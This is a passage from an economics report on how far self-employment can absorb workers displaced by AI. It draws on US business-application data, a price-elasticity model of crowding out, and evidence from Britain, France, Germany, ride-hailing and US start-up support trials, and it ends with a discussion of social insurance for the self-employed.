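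The weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Among the weaker owners, about 51 percent of those with the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business, compared with 39 percent of those without it. Discounts and advertisements reduce profit unless they bring in enough new customers. The stronger owners more often chose changes that suited their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or selling a car-wash detergent that was in demand. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise to complement access to AI.

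Displaced professionals could resemble either group. A tax adviser who starts her own practice knows enough tax law to catch a bad AI answer about it, but she may never have set a price or looked for a client, so she could follow generic business advice as the weaker Kenyan owners did. Lu and colleagues warn that AI can make founders overconfident as well as more capable. Overconfidence is particularly dangerous for someone living on severance pay.

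The experiment tested advice from a 2023 model. Today's models are much better, and they can build a website or prepare accounts as well as explain how. That could help weak founders more than advice did. These founders would still have to decide what to sell and how much to charge, unless they left those decisions to AI too.

### Half a million applications a month

Americans filed a seasonally adjusted 501,609 applications for new businesses in October 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups*). The monthly average from January 2025 to October 2026 was 495,666, about 70 percent more than in 2018 and 2019. Few of the new businesses are likely to hire. Only 34,131 of October's applicants, or 6.8 percent, said they planned to pay wages, down from 38,257 in November 2025, according to FRED's *Business Applications with Planned Wages*.

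The Census Bureau also projects how many applicants will have employees within four quarters. The February figures in the table come from the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026). The figures for later months are those first published, including the September figures from the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Applications | Projected to have employees within four quarters | Share |
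|---|---|---|---|
| February | 496,443 | 28,994 | 5.8% |
| July | 578,926 | 29,959 | 5.2% |
| September | 534,947 | 29,022 | 5.4% |
| October | 501,609 | 27,867 | 5.6% |

July had about 82,000 more applications than February but fewer than 1,000 more projected employers. The share of applications projected to become employers was much higher in the past, averaging 10.2 percent since 2005 according to Finder, a comparison website. At that rate, the smaller number of applications in 2018 and 2019 would have produced about 30,000 projected employers a month, slightly more than now. Nearly all of the growth in applications since then therefore seems to come from businesses that are not expected to hire soon.

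Duprey thinks AI is the most likely reason for the boom, and adds that workers who feel insecure may be setting up a second source of income. The timing only partly supports the AI explanation. PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026) reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities counted 5.6 million applications in 2025, up 24 percent since ChatGPT's launch, with the strongest growth in the sectors most exposed to AI. That implies about 376,000 applications a month before the launch, which was already nearly 30 percent above the 2018–19 average, so much of the increase since 2018–19 came before ChatGPT.

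### From an application to a living

A business application is a request for a federal tax number, and filing one doesn't mean the applicant has a customer. Some applicants drop their plans. Others operate for years without hiring anyone, as Nordqvist notes, so a low hiring rate doesn't mean the businesses failed. The count of applications also misses many freelancers, who can use their own Social Security number if they have no employees.

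Even a business with customers may not support its owner. If the analyst files an application in October and sends one client a $3,000 invoice in December, she has a working business. But she needs about $117,000 in revenue a year to live as well as she did on her old salary.

None of this evidence shows that the new one-person firms pay their owners a living income. The studies of new firms count registrations, launches and job titles, and the Kenyan experiment followed existing businesses for only two months. The Census Bureau publishes yearly receipts for businesses without employees, but receipts are sales before expenses, and totals that combine old and new firms can't show how recent founders are doing. A good test would be to follow people who started businesses alone after 2022 through their tax returns, and compare their profits with their earlier wages and with the earnings of similar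 people who took jobs.

### Who keeps the savings?

The main objection to the optimistic case is that competitors and clients can use AI too, as the Bangladeshi freelancers found. The payroll manager saves $38,000 by building her tool with AI, but so can any other payroll manager with the same idea. If several of them do it, competition will probably push the price below $30 a month. Her customers might also build their own tool or ask a chatbot to check their payroll.

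New products have already become more alike. Cheng and Gao analyzed 291,314 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products, and found that the share of distinctive launches fell from 25 to 16 percent after ChatGPT's release (cited in Lu et al.). The drop occurred particularly in categories where AI could easily help with ideas. It may have other causes, but it is consistent with many founders asking similar models for ideas.

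To keep the savings from AI as income, a founder needs something that competitors and clients can't get from the same AI subscription. She might have clients who already trust her, or detailed knowledge of an industry, which may partly explain why laid-off Brazilian managers' businesses lasted longer in industries they knew. A licence can also help where the law requires one, as can a willingness to take responsibility for mistakes.

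The payroll manager may have some of these advantages. If she knows the tax rules for restaurants, has worked with a dozen restaurant owners and agrees to pay the penalty when she misses an error, a cheaper tool can't fully replace her service. But she would need insurance or savings to make that promise, and she could probably serve fewer customers than if she sold only software. A payroll clerk who can use the same AI but knows no owners would find it much harder to charge more than the software costs.

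## How many people can self-employment take in at once?

A laid-off payroll manager who knows a dozen restaurant owners may be able to make a living doing their payroll. If every payroll manager in the city loses her job in the same year, they will all call the same restaurants, which have no more staff to pay than before. Studies of individual founders easily miss this problem because a single newcomer takes only a little work from each of hundreds of competitors. Her income counts as a gain, while their losses are too small to notice. When thousands of newcomers arrive together, they noticeably lower everyone's income, including their own.

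### What happens to prices

How far incomes fall depends on how much more customers buy when prices drop. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose that the elasticity, ε, is the same at every price, and that N sellers each produce q units. To sell all N × q units, they have to accept a price proportional to (N × q)^(−1/ε). Each seller's revenue is that price times q, so:

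revenue per seller is proportional to q^(1 − 1/ε) × N^(−1/ε)

If the number of sellers rises by 20 percent and the elasticity is 1, customers spend the same total as before, so each seller's revenue falls to 1/1.2 of its old level, a drop of 16.7 percent. At an elasticity of 2, customers spend more in total, and each seller's revenue drops by only 8.7 percent. The last column of the table covers the case where AI also lets every seller produce twice as much.

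| Elasticity | Revenue per seller with 20% more sellers | The same, if each seller's output also doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −31% | −65% |
| 1 | −16.7% | −16.7% |
| 2 | −8.7% | +29% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy only a little more when the price falls, so the extra output mostly lowers the price. In this example, sellers are better off only if the elasticity is above about 1.26.

The elasticity probably varies a lot between services. A small firm needs only one tax return a year, whatever the price, but it might order ten product videos instead of one if they got cheaper. Nails Magazine's *The Asian Influence* describes how Vietnamese-run nail salons in the United States drove prices down and brought in customers who had never had a manicure.

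The formula assumes that all sellers offer the same service, sell everything they can produce and stay in business whatever they earn. It also covers revenue rather than profit, so it leaves out any savings on expenses. The least realistic assumption is that customers want as much from freelancers as before at any given price. Customers can use AI too, and if they wanted 40 percent less at every price, the 29 percent gain in the bottom row would disappear.

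Elasticity may also affect how many people lose their jobs. In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, Fofanah (2026) simulated a labour market of 300 people in which AI systems apply for the same jobs as humans. The AI systems raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points when demand for the firms' products had an elasticity of 1.5, but by only 0.3 points when it was 8, because firms then expanded and kept more people on. The parameters are stylised and the results are not forecasts. But if the mechanism is right, the occupations that lose the most jobs will tend to be those in which freelancers find the fewest extra customers, so D and c would be high together.

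The formula also gives a rough value for c, the share crowded out, if we count incomes instead of people. At an elasticity of 2, 20 percent more sellers raise total revenue by 9.5 percent, enough to support about half of the newcomers at the old income. The rest of the newcomers' income comes out of existing sellers' revenue, so c is about 0.5. It is about 0.25 at an elasticity of 4. At an elasticity of 1, c is 1 because newcomers add nothing to total revenue.

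### Britain after the financial crisis

Britain has seen something close to a test of large-scale entry into self-employment. Between 2007–08 and 2015–16, the number of sole traders, who each own an unincorporated business, rose by 25 percent, from about 3.3 million to 4.1 million. Cribb, Miller and Pope (2019), in *Who are business owners and what are they doing*, found from tax records that, after inflation, sole traders' total profit fell by 2 percent over this period and their mean profit fell by 21 percent, to £12,100 a year.

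With 25 percent more sellers and an elasticity of 1, the formula predicts a fall of 20 percent. The match may be a coincidence, because a deep recession was reducing demand at the same time. The formula also describes total sales rather than profits, and sales did worse. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British research institute, reports that sole traders' combined turnover fell by 19 percent in real terms.

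Sole traders who had been in business all along accounted for most of the lost income. Between 2007–08 and 2011–12, their mean profit fell by about £2,500, or 16 percent, although it normally rises. Newcomers earned less than average, but they always do. Changes in sole traders' age, sex, industry, region and other recorded characteristics explain less than a tenth of the fall in mean profit.

Crowding out could explain the losses among existing traders, but so could weak demand, and Cribb and colleagues don't determine which was the cause. The timing suggests that demand mattered more. After correcting a long-standing error in the official figures, Delestre, Jacobs-Strom and colleagues (2025) found in *New trends in self-employment and top incomes* that growth in self-employment sped up only after 2009–10. Mean profits fell most steeply before 2012 and then rose slightly by 2015–16, while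 the number of sole traders kept growing. Crowding out alone would have kept pushing profits down, though a recovery in demand could have hidden some of its effect.

According to a separate IFS briefing, sole traders' median weekly earnings were almost 25 percent below their 2007–08 level in 2012–13 and still 13 percent below it in 2018–19, whereas employees had made up their losses by 2016–17. Sole traders earned less mainly because they worked fewer hours. At the worst of the recession, about 15 percent of solo self-employed people wanted more work.

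By headcount, self-employment absorbed many people. Solo self-employment accounted for 38 percent of the growth in British employment between the crisis and 2019. Among people entering solo self-employment, the share who had been unemployed in the previous quarter doubled from 14 percent in 2008 to 28 percent in 2009, so for many it was probably a way out of unemployment. But it may have held down employees' pay. Where sole traders made up one percentage point more of the local labour force, employees' real wages grew by about 0.3 percent less the following year. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that some sole traders would take a job if they could find one, which weakens employees' bargaining position. The term c does not include any such loss to employees.

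Much of the growth also turned out to be temporary. Self-employment fell from just under 5.0 million to just over 4.2 million between 2019–20 and 2021–22 in the main British household survey, according to Delestre and colleagues. LSE's *Self-employed working hours return to pre-Covid levels after five-year slump* reports that it has been broadly stable since. The number may now be rising again. In June 2026, Resolution Foundation's *Volatile labour market delivers real wage falls in the private sector* noted that self-employed jobs were growing far faster than regular employment, while company payroll jobs were falling.

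### Crowding out in France

A French reform offers more direct evidence on c. Before it, unemployed people who started a business gave up their future claims to benefits. The reform let them keep those claims and top up their business income with benefits, and a very large number of unemployed people then started firms (Hombert, Schoar and colleagues, *Does Unemployment Insurance Change the Selection into Entrepreneurship*).

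Hombert, Schoar and colleagues (2020) found in *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity* that these firms created jobs, but existing firms lost almost as many. That puts c close to 1. The new firms could have taken customers from existing ones, as the payroll managers would, or they could have hired people who would otherwise have worked there. The second is less worrying, since those workers still have jobs. The 2017 draft of the paper reports that the new jobs were more productive than the ones they replaced, so the switch may even have made the economy more productive.

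The result comes from a change in benefit rules rather than from technology, and it covers all kinds of firms, not only those selling office work. Crowding out could be even stronger for a displaced translator in a shrinking market, though it would probably be weaker for one who moves into a growing field.

### Idle time in ride-hailing

Where the price is fixed, newcomers can't compete by charging less, so sellers share the customers and wait longer between them. Uber sets its fares but lets drivers work whenever they like. *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023) uses 138 weeks of data from 36 American cities, between 2014 and 2017, to compare what happened as Uber changed its fares in different cities at different times.

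When Uber raised its basic fare by 10 percent, drivers' hourly pay rose by about 6 percent in the first week. Drivers then worked more hours and others joined them, while passengers travelled about 2.5 percent less. The share of working time that drivers spent with a passenger fell by about 7 percent. After roughly eight weeks, hourly pay was back near its old level, with a long-run gain of 0.7 percent that could be due to chance. Passengers got their cars sooner because more drivers were waiting nearby.

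Hall and Knoepfle worked for Uber and held its shares, and a finding that higher fares do little for drivers' hourly pay suits the company. But the pattern was similar for fare cuts and fare rises, and other research supports the result. Hall and colleagues compare it with an earlier study by Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti of American estate agents, who earn a fixed percentage of the sale price. Over ten years, higher house prices did not raise agents' earnings, because more people became agents and each sold fewer homes. *Minimum Earnings Regulation and the Stability of Marketplaces* also finds, using a calibrated model, that as long as anyone can start driving, a legal minimum for earnings can do little to raise drivers' pay and leaves drivers idle for longer.

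For a displaced professional, a day without paid work is the equivalent of an Uber driver's empty car. If new competitors reduced the days the analyst can bill by 7 percent, from 150 to about 140 a year, she would need to charge about $840 a day instead of $783 to match her old salary. The competition would also make it harder to raise her rate, because freelancers, unlike Uber drivers, can undercut each other.

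Entry is slower in some professions. Almost anyone with a suitable car can drive for Uber, while a tax adviser needs years of training. But the training requirement gives her less protection from competition after layoffs in her own profession, because the others who lose their jobs have the same training.

### When self-employment hides a shortage of jobs

Even if newcomers find some customers, a rise in self-employment can hide unemployment. Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2021), in *Labor Rationing*, tested this in 60 villages in the Indian state of Odisha, where many men earn their living from casual daily labour. In randomly chosen villages, they gave an average of 24 percent of these men manufacturing jobs outside the village for two to four weeks. In the other villages, they hired only one to five workers.

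In the months when work was scarce, removing a quarter of the workers changed neither wages nor the total amount of paid work in the village. The men who stayed did the work the others would have done, and their rate of wage employment rose by 38 percent. Among workers who had signed up for the outside jobs, self-employment fell by 24 percent. Breza and colleagues conclude that in the slack season, at least 24 percent of self-employment among these casual workers existed only because they couldn't find a job at the going wage.

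In busy months, the same experiment raised wages by 5 percent and cut local employment by 22 percent, as one would expect when few workers are spare. So people can run the same kind of business by choice in one month and for lack of a job in another. Standard government survey questions on unemployment did not detect the slack-season job shortage, because someone minding a small plot or a stall counts as working.

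Casual labourers in Odisha are very different from laid-off analysts, so the 24 percent figure shouldn't be applied to analysts. But if displaced analysts called themselves consultants while they waited for office jobs, official statistics would hide the shortage of those jobs in the same way. In Britain, 29 percent of self-employed people say they would move to an employee job for the same pay, according to LSE, down from 41 percent in the previous survey. Such answers are less reliable evidence than what people do when a job becomes available.

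### One million displaced workers

The cases below apply the identity D × e × s × (1 − c) to one million displaced cognitive workers, a few years after they lose their jobs. For e × s, they use the share of displaced workers whom researchers later found to be self-employed, which was about 2 percent in the lower Swedish figures, 5 percent in the American survey and 9 percent among Nokia's graduates. These shares already leave out people who had stopped working for themselves, so there is no need for a separate survival rate.

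Nobody has measured c for displaced office workers. The low case uses 0.9, an interpretation of "almost one-for-one" in France. The other two cases use the values the price formula gives for assumed elasticities of 2 and 4.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers (D) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| In self-employment a few years later (e × s) | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| Share crowded out (c) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
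| **People absorbed** | **2,000** | **25,000** | **67,500** |

Even in the high case, self-employment absorbs fewer than 7 in 100 displaced workers. The cases include people regardless of whether they earn enough to live on, so the number who meet the full definition of absorption would be lower.

Changing one input of the middle case at a time shows how much each one matters.

| Change to the middle case | People absorbed |
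|---|---|
| None | 25,000 |
| Everyone who enters stays (s rises from 0.75 to 1) | 33,000 |
| e × s is 2% | 10,000 |
| e × s is 9% | 45,000 |
| c is 0.9 | 5,000 |
| c is 0.25 | 37,500 |

Survival has the smallest effect on the result. At the Norwegian quit rate, about 6.7 percent tried self-employment, and keeping all of them in business would add only about 8,000 people. Crowding out (c) has the largest effect. The result is 7.5 times as high at the best value of c as at the worst, compared with 4.5 times for entry times survival (e × s). This is partly because little is known about c, so its plausible range is very wide. Entry still limits the total. Even with no closures and no crowding out, self-employment could absorb only the 67,000 people who tried it.

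The amount of crowding depends on which trades the newcomers enter. In the middle case, 50,000 of them are in business, equal to about a third of 1 percent of the 14.7 million Americans who lived on self-employment alone in 2018, according to Goetz and colleagues. Prices would barely move if the newcomers spread out across every trade, but if they all sold the same service in a market with 250,000 freelancers, they would increase the number of sellers by 20 percent, as in the price example. Displaced copywriters and analysts are more likely to cluster, because they mostly sell what they know how to do.

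The inputs could also be well outside these ranges if employers stopped hiring. Suppose the lack of jobs pushed 20 percent of displaced workers into lasting self-employment, more than twice Nokia's rate, and c rose to 0.9 because they were all looking for customers at once. Four times as many people would be in business as in the middle case, but self-employment would absorb 5,000 fewer, for a total of 20,000.

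## Does public support for business start-ups help the unemployed?

Public support makes unemployed people who already want to start a business more likely to run one, but it has had less effect on their incomes. Only one of the American trials found a clear rise in total earnings, and at least half of that rise came from wage jobs.

Governments mainly use four kinds of support, often together. Training and advice help people who don't know how to set a price or register a firm. Continued unemployment benefits let founders pay their rent while they look for customers, without having to apply for jobs as other claimants must. A grant or lump sum covers equipment and other start-up costs. Protected benefit rights let founders claim their remaining benefits if the business fails, which makes starting one less risky.

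Any of these can lead to deadweight, which is public money spent on people who would have done the same without it. If a programme pays 100 people to start businesses and 80 of them would have started anyway, deadweight is 80 percent, even if all 100 businesses do well. To measure it, researchers need to know what similar people do without support. The most reliable method is a randomised trial, in which a lottery decides which eligible applicants get help. Since only luck separates the two groups, any later difference between them is due to either the programme or chance.

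### Washington and Massachusetts

The US government ran two trials of start-up support for people on unemployment benefits, in Washington State from 1989 to 1991 and in Massachusetts from 1990 to 1993. *Self Employment Assistance* (Vroman, 1997) summarises the results. About 1,500 people took part in Washington (3.6 percent of those eligible) and 1,200 in Massachusetts (1.9 percent).

In both states, the programme group received weekly payments equal to their unemployment benefits while they trained and wrote business plans. In Washington, but not Massachusetts, people who reached certain milestones also received the rest of their benefits as a lump sum. Massachusetts accepted only people who were likely to use up their benefits before finding work.

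The table shows how the programme group differed from the control group about 32 months after enrolling, with money amounts in 1990 dollars. To make the states comparable, the Washington figures cover only participants who would have met the Massachusetts rule.

| Programme group compared with control group | Washington | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Had been self-employed since enrolling | +22 points | +11 points |
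| Months worked per year | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Yearly wages | −$1,718 | +$2,322 |
| Yearly earnings from all work | +$1,086 (could be chance) | +$4,608 |
| Unemployment benefits received, including lump sums | +$1,308 | −$833 |

Washington's programme created more self-employment than Massachusetts's but did less for total earnings. Its participants spent more time on their businesses and less in wage jobs, so lower wage income offset much of their gain in business income. In Massachusetts, participants earned more from wage jobs than the control group did. Vroman suggests that the programme may have given them skills or information that employers also valued.

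The trials can't show that lump sums are a bad idea. The lottery assigned people to groups within each state, so differences between the two states' results could also come from their different job markets or from running the programmes in different years. Around a quarter of participants also didn't answer the last survey.

Congress nevertheless followed the Massachusetts model in 1993, when it authorised a national scheme with weekly payments and no lump sums. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Self-Employment Programs* (1995), the final report on both trials, recommended making such support permanent.

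### Later American trials

Project GATE, a randomised trial in Maine, Minnesota and Pennsylvania in the 2000s, offered training and counselling to anyone who wanted to start or expand a business. *Supporting Self-Employment as a Reemployment Strategy* (Hock, Anderson and Santillano, 2018) reports that it increased entry into self-employment, especially among people on unemployment benefits, but had no lasting effect on self-employment or earnings. Its successor, GATE II, targeted displaced workers who were older or lived in rural areas. It increased entry in North Carolina and Virginia, but people stayed self-employed for longer only in North Carolina.

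The Self-Employment Training (SET) pilot is the most relevant programme for displaced office workers. It ran from 2013 to 2017 in Chicago, Cleveland, Los Angeles and Portland. It served unemployed and underemployed people who proposed a business in a field they knew. Of the 1,981 applicants in the trial, 57 percent had a bachelor's degree and 88 percent had no wage job. The programme group got up to a year of training and regular contact with an adviser, and could apply for a grant of up to $1,000. Hock and colleagues surveyed the programme and control groups after 18 months.

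| | Programme group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed at some point since enrolling | 77% | 71% |
| Self-employed at 18 months | 68% | 56% |
| Spent at least 20 hours a week on the business over the past year | 31% | 25% |
| In any kind of work at 18 months | 92% | 88% |
| Earnings from all work over the past year | $21,118 | $21,744 |

SET raised self-employment by about 12 percentage points but employment of any kind by less than 4, because most of the extra self-employed people would otherwise have had only a wage job. About 60 percent of each group had a wage job at 18 months. In the programme group, 35 percent had both a wage job and a business, compared with 28 percent in the control group.

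The small difference in earnings could easily be due to chance. The earnings question also covered only months 7 to 18, when many of the businesses were still new, so it would have missed any later gains. But average earnings of about $21,000 are low for a group where most people had a degree. Nearly everyone was working by the end of the trial, but many were probably not earning enough to live on.

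The programme clearly increased self-employment in Portland (76 percent against 59 percent) and Cleveland (60 against 45), but not in Chicago or Los Angeles. Portland and Cleveland were also the two cities where participants on unemployment benefits could stop applying for jobs. That may have helped, but the cities differed in other ways. In Chicago, for example, advisers were so overloaded that some participants had to wait for a first meeting, and fewer than a quarter received a grant.

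### Most applicants would have started anyway

More than half of the applicants the lottery turned away were self-employed 18 months later, because every applicant already had a business in mind, and 37 percent were running one or had done so in the past five years. Among long-tenured displaced workers in general, only about 5 percent were self-employed in January 2026. Without a control group, officials could have cited the 68 percent as proof that SET worked, even though most of those people would have been self-employed without the programme.

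The two rates give a rough estimate of deadweight:

deadweight = share self-employed without support ÷ share self-employed with support

For SET this is 56 ÷ 68, or 82 percent, close to the 85 percent implied by the estimates for Nokia's private grants. For people who tried self-employment at any point, it is 71 ÷ 77, or 92 percent.

Not all of that money was wasted. SET raised the share who had tried self-employment by 6 percentage points and the share still self-employed at 18 months by 12, so it seems to have worked partly by keeping people from giving up. Some people who would have started a business without help may still have needed an adviser to keep it going. Whether staying self-employed was good for them depends on what they could have earned in a job, and the earnings data show neither a gain nor a loss.

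The trial also measured only the effect of extra help, since 63 percent of the control group found some kind of business support elsewhere, compared with 87 percent of the programme group. SET might have made more of a difference in a town with no other support.

Even so, a programme like this can't move many people into self-employment unless far more of them apply. If 3.6 percent of one million displaced workers took part, as in Washington, that would be 36,000 people. If the programme raised self-employment among them by 12 percentage points, as SET did, about 4,300 more would be self-employed, before any crowding out. Wider advertising could attract more people, but they would probably be less keen on self-employment than those who applied to SET, and the 12-point effect might not hold for them.

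### Few Americans can get this support

In 1993 Congress authorised Self-Employment Assistance (SEA), which states can choose to offer. Participants receive their usual unemployment benefits while working full time on setting up a business. They must have lost their jobs permanently and be likely to use up their benefits.

Only 1,404 people nationwide took part in Self-Employment Assistance in 2022, down from a peak of 3,572 in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Self-Employment Assistance (SEA) Program* (2023). Eight states had active programmes, but four of them had no participants, and all but nine of the participants were in New York or Oregon. New York's programme was due to end in December 2023 unless the state renewed it.

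Federal law allows up to 5 percent of a state's benefit claimants to take part in Self-Employment Assistance (SEA), but fewer than 1 percent do. One reason is that states have to provide training and advice but can't use unemployment funds to pay for them, and the programme isn't allowed to cost more than ordinary benefits would have. Another is that people who join usually give up the extra weeks of benefits that governments offer in recessions. Participation fell from 3,482 in 2019 to 903 in 2020, when far more people were unemployed, although the pandemic was also a bad time to open a business. If AI caused a wave of layoffs and Congress responded by extending benefits, displaced workers would have the same reason to stay out of SEA.

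Oregon's programme has grown since then. The State of Oregon's *9161* (2026), a quarterly return to the federal government, lists 1,347 people receiving $7.4 million in SEA benefits in the last quarter of 2025. Participants created 69 businesses that quarter, and SEA businesses had total recorded revenue of about $187,000. Many participants were presumably still preparing to open their businesses. The return has no control group, so it can't show how many of the 69 businesses would have started without SEA.

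A bill in Congress, H.R. 6431, would open the scheme to people who are unlikely to use up their benefits, according to congress.wiki's *New Opportunities for Business Ownership and Self-Sufficiency Act* (2025). That would suit displaced professionals who expect to find another job but would rather try a business. It could also increase deadweight, because people with better prospects are more likely to manage without help.

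### Germany's start-up subsidies

Germany has supported far more founders. In 2004, start-up subsidies took up nearly 17 percent of its spending on active labour market programmes, which also include training and job creation. *Start-up subsidies for the unemployed* (Caliendo and Künn, 2011) studied the two subsidies Germany offered at the time. The bridging allowance continued a founder's unemployment benefits for six months, with a supplement for social insurance, and the other subsidy paid smaller monthly sums for up to three years.

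Five years after starting their businesses, more than 80 percent of participants were working for themselves or for an employer. Caliendo and Künn also compared participants with unemployed people who had not taken part but were similar in education, work history and other characteristics. Participants were more likely to be in work and had higher incomes. The subsidies tended to help disadvantaged groups most.

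These results are much more favourable than the American ones, but the method is weaker. Matching can't account for whether someone has a client waiting or is determined to succeed, so part of the gap may reflect who applied.

Later research partly answers this objection. Germany replaced the two subsidies with a single one in 2006, and in late 2011 it cut that subsidy and let employment offices decide who received it. *New Evidence on Long-Term Effects of Start-Up Subsidies* found large effects on employment and income up to 40 months after people joined the reformed programme. It reached similar estimates using differences in how readily local offices granted the subsidy, which have little to do with any one applicant's determination.

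Deadweight is a separate problem, and it was one of the reasons for the 2011 cuts. Matching compares subsidised founders mainly with people who kept looking for a job. It therefore measures what a subsidised business does for someone, and not what the subsidy does for a person who would have started the business anyway. If d is the share of participants who would have started without the money, B is the benefit of a subsidised business compared with not starting one, and P is what the money adds for those who would have started regardless, then:

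effect of the subsidy = (1 − d) × B + d × P

Suppose a subsidised business raises someone's chance of being in work by 20 percentage points. If 82 percent of recipients would have started a business anyway, as in the SET trial, and the money made no difference to them, the subsidy's average effect is only 3.6 points. If the money instead raised these people's chance of being in work by 5 points, for instance by helping their businesses survive the first year, the average effect is 7.7 points.

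German deadweight may have been lower than 82 percent. Caliendo and other colleagues later surveyed subsidised founders and concluded that deadweight was much smaller than critics assumed. But founders may not know what they would have done without the money, and some may not want to admit they didn't need it.

### Keeping benefit rights in France

France reduced the risk of starting a business instead of paying people to start one. A reform let unemployed founders keep their benefit rights and gave them up to three years to use them. Employment offices began to publicise the reform in 2002.

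Suppose someone receives €1,200 a month in benefits and has a business idea that might bring in €2,000 a month or only €300. Before the reform, she risked having to live on €300 if she started the business. The reform let her keep enough of her benefits to bring her income up to €1,200 if the business earned less, for as long as her rights lasted. Someone sure of making €2,000 would gain nothing, because every euro of business income reduced her benefits by a euro. The reform therefore mainly helped people who were unsure whether their business would work.

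Hombert and colleagues compared industries because they had no lottery to rely on. Unemployed people tend to start one-person businesses, which are common in trades such as taxi driving and rare in others such as wholesale. If the reform worked, the number of new firms should have risen more in industries where one-person businesses are common, and it did. In the quarter of industries with the highest share of sole proprietors among new firms, the number of firms founded rose 12 to 14 percentage points more than in the quarter with the lowest.

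This design supports a causal claim if nothing else favoured the exposed industries at the same time. Total sales grew about equally in both groups, so a stronger recovery in the exposed industries is an unlikely explanation. Firm creation also rose most in industries where the share of unemployed founders had increased, a pattern that did not appear in the years before the reform.

The easier terms do not appear to have attracted weaker founders. In the exposed industries, new firms were no more likely than before to close within two years and about as likely to hire, and their founders were no less educated. This is compatible with Galindo da Fonseca's finding that unemployed Canadians start firms that are smaller and fail more often, because he compared unemployed founders with employed ones, while the French study compared founders before and after the reform. The reform may have drawn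 in people whose ideas were as good as those of earlier founders but who could not risk failing.

The effect on existing firms is less certain than the study's phrase "almost one-for-one" suggests. In the most exposed industries, Hombert and colleagues estimate that new firms created between 9,000 and 24,000 jobs a year and that small existing firms lost about 8,000. They found no measurable effect on large firms. The lower figure assumes that company records already include the founder's own job, and the higher one adds it. Crowding out (c) is therefore about 0.9 using the lower figure and 0.33 using the higher one. If 50,000 of one million displaced workers were in business, self-employment would absorb 5,000 people if c is 0.9 and about 33,000 if it is 0.33.

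Hombert and colleagues put the net cost of the reform at roughly €10,000 per job. They didn't compare founders' incomes with those of unemployed people who looked for jobs instead, so the study can't show whether starting a business left the founders better off.

### France cuts back

France has since made its rules less generous. People who lost their jobs from April 2025 can use only 60 percent of their remaining benefit rights while running a business. Unédic, which manages French unemployment insurance, lists this limit among measures against windfall gains, or deadweight, in *Impact de la convention d'assurance chômage du 15 novembre 2024* (2025). It expected the limit to affect about 100,000 new claimants in the first year, reduce the median affected person's benefits by 27 percent and eventually save €840 million a year. Founders can ask a joint committee of unions and employers to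 review their case, according to Unédic's *Rapport des instances paritaires 2025* (2026).

The limit particularly affects the kind of people whom AI might displace. Unédic found that those affected had more education and higher benefits than the average claimant, and had more often held a permanent job. A 45-year-old analyst with the maximum of 18 months of benefits can now draw them for about 11 months while she builds a practice. If she already has clients, the limit saves the state money and does little harm to her plans, but otherwise it removes part of the insurance that made the 2002 reform effective.

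Founders can instead take a lump sum based on their remaining unemployment benefit entitlement. It is paid in two instalments, according to les-aides.fr's *Aide à la Reprise ou à la Création d'Entreprise (ARCE)*. Under the 2025 rules, founders who have taken a full-time permanent job no longer receive the second instalment.

### Would it work for people displaced by AI?

None of these studies tested a programme on workers displaced by AI. The American trials all ended before generative AI, and the French estimates cover 1999 to 2007.

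These results may not carry over to workers displaced by AI, because the programmes depended on conditions that AI could change. SET asked applicants to propose a business in a field they knew, and 86 percent had worked in the industry they chose. A laid-off copywriter who did the same could be going back into a market that is losing customers. Much of the Massachusetts gain came from wage jobs, which participants could get only because employers were hiring.

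Randomised trials of individuals also do not capture most crowding out. This hardly matters with 1,000 participants across four cities, but it would matter if a government trained thousands of displaced bookkeepers at once.

A better test would offer support to every displaced office worker in towns chosen by lottery. Researchers could then compare the total income of everyone in the affected trades, including people who were already self-employed, with the total in towns without the programme. They could also randomly offer some participants help with selling their old skills and others help with moving into a different line of work, to see which group earned more a few years later.

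## What protection do displaced workers need if they work for themselves?

Displaced workers who start a business lose most of the insurance that came with their jobs, and governments have struggled to replace it. Unemployment benefit is probably the easiest to replace, because these workers earned rights to it as employees and could keep them in case the business fails. Sick pay, health cover and pensions are harder, because someone has to pay the employer's share.

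### What a worker gives up

In the United States, employers' payroll taxes fund state unemployment insurance, so it typically excludes freelancers and other self-employed people, according to Equitable Growth, a research organisation. The table shows the protection a newly self-employed professional can usually expect in four countries.

| | United States | Britain | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
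| Unemployment benefit | None | Means-tested benefit only | Only if she opts in soon after starting | Small flat benefit with strict conditions |
| Sick pay | None | None from an employer | Nothing for the first six weeks, optional cover after that | Daily allowance from the public scheme |
| Health cover | She buys her own | Unchanged | Compulsory, but she also pays the employer's share | Public cover, with her own contributions |
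| Pension | Social Security, and she pays both halves of the tax | State pension, with no employer contribution | Often no compulsory pension | Compulsory, and she pays all of it |

Workers who become self-employed stand to lose the most in health cover in the United States, and in pensions in Britain and Germany. The IFS found that only 16 percent of self-employed Britons were saving in a private pension in 2018, down from 48 percent in 1998.

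### Why the self-employed are hard to insure

An insurer can check an employee's wages and ask the employer why the job ended. A freelancer reports her own income and can often shift it from one month to another, for instance by sending December's invoices in January. The insurer also can't easily tell whether she has lost her clients or turned work down.

Another problem with voluntary insurance is that the people most likely to claim are the most eager to join. Suppose a policy pays $10,000 when a freelancer runs out of work. Half of all freelancers have a 5 percent chance of claiming each year, and the other half have a 25 percent chance. If everyone joins, an annual premium of $1,500 covers the claims. But the safer half would get back only $500 a year on average, so many of them will stay out, and the premium will have to rise towards $2,500.

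AI could make this worse, because copywriters who see demand falling would rush to join and then make claims at the same time. Compulsory membership keeps lower-risk workers in, but a fund designed for ordinary business failures could still run out of money if a whole occupation lost its clients.

### How existing schemes have fared

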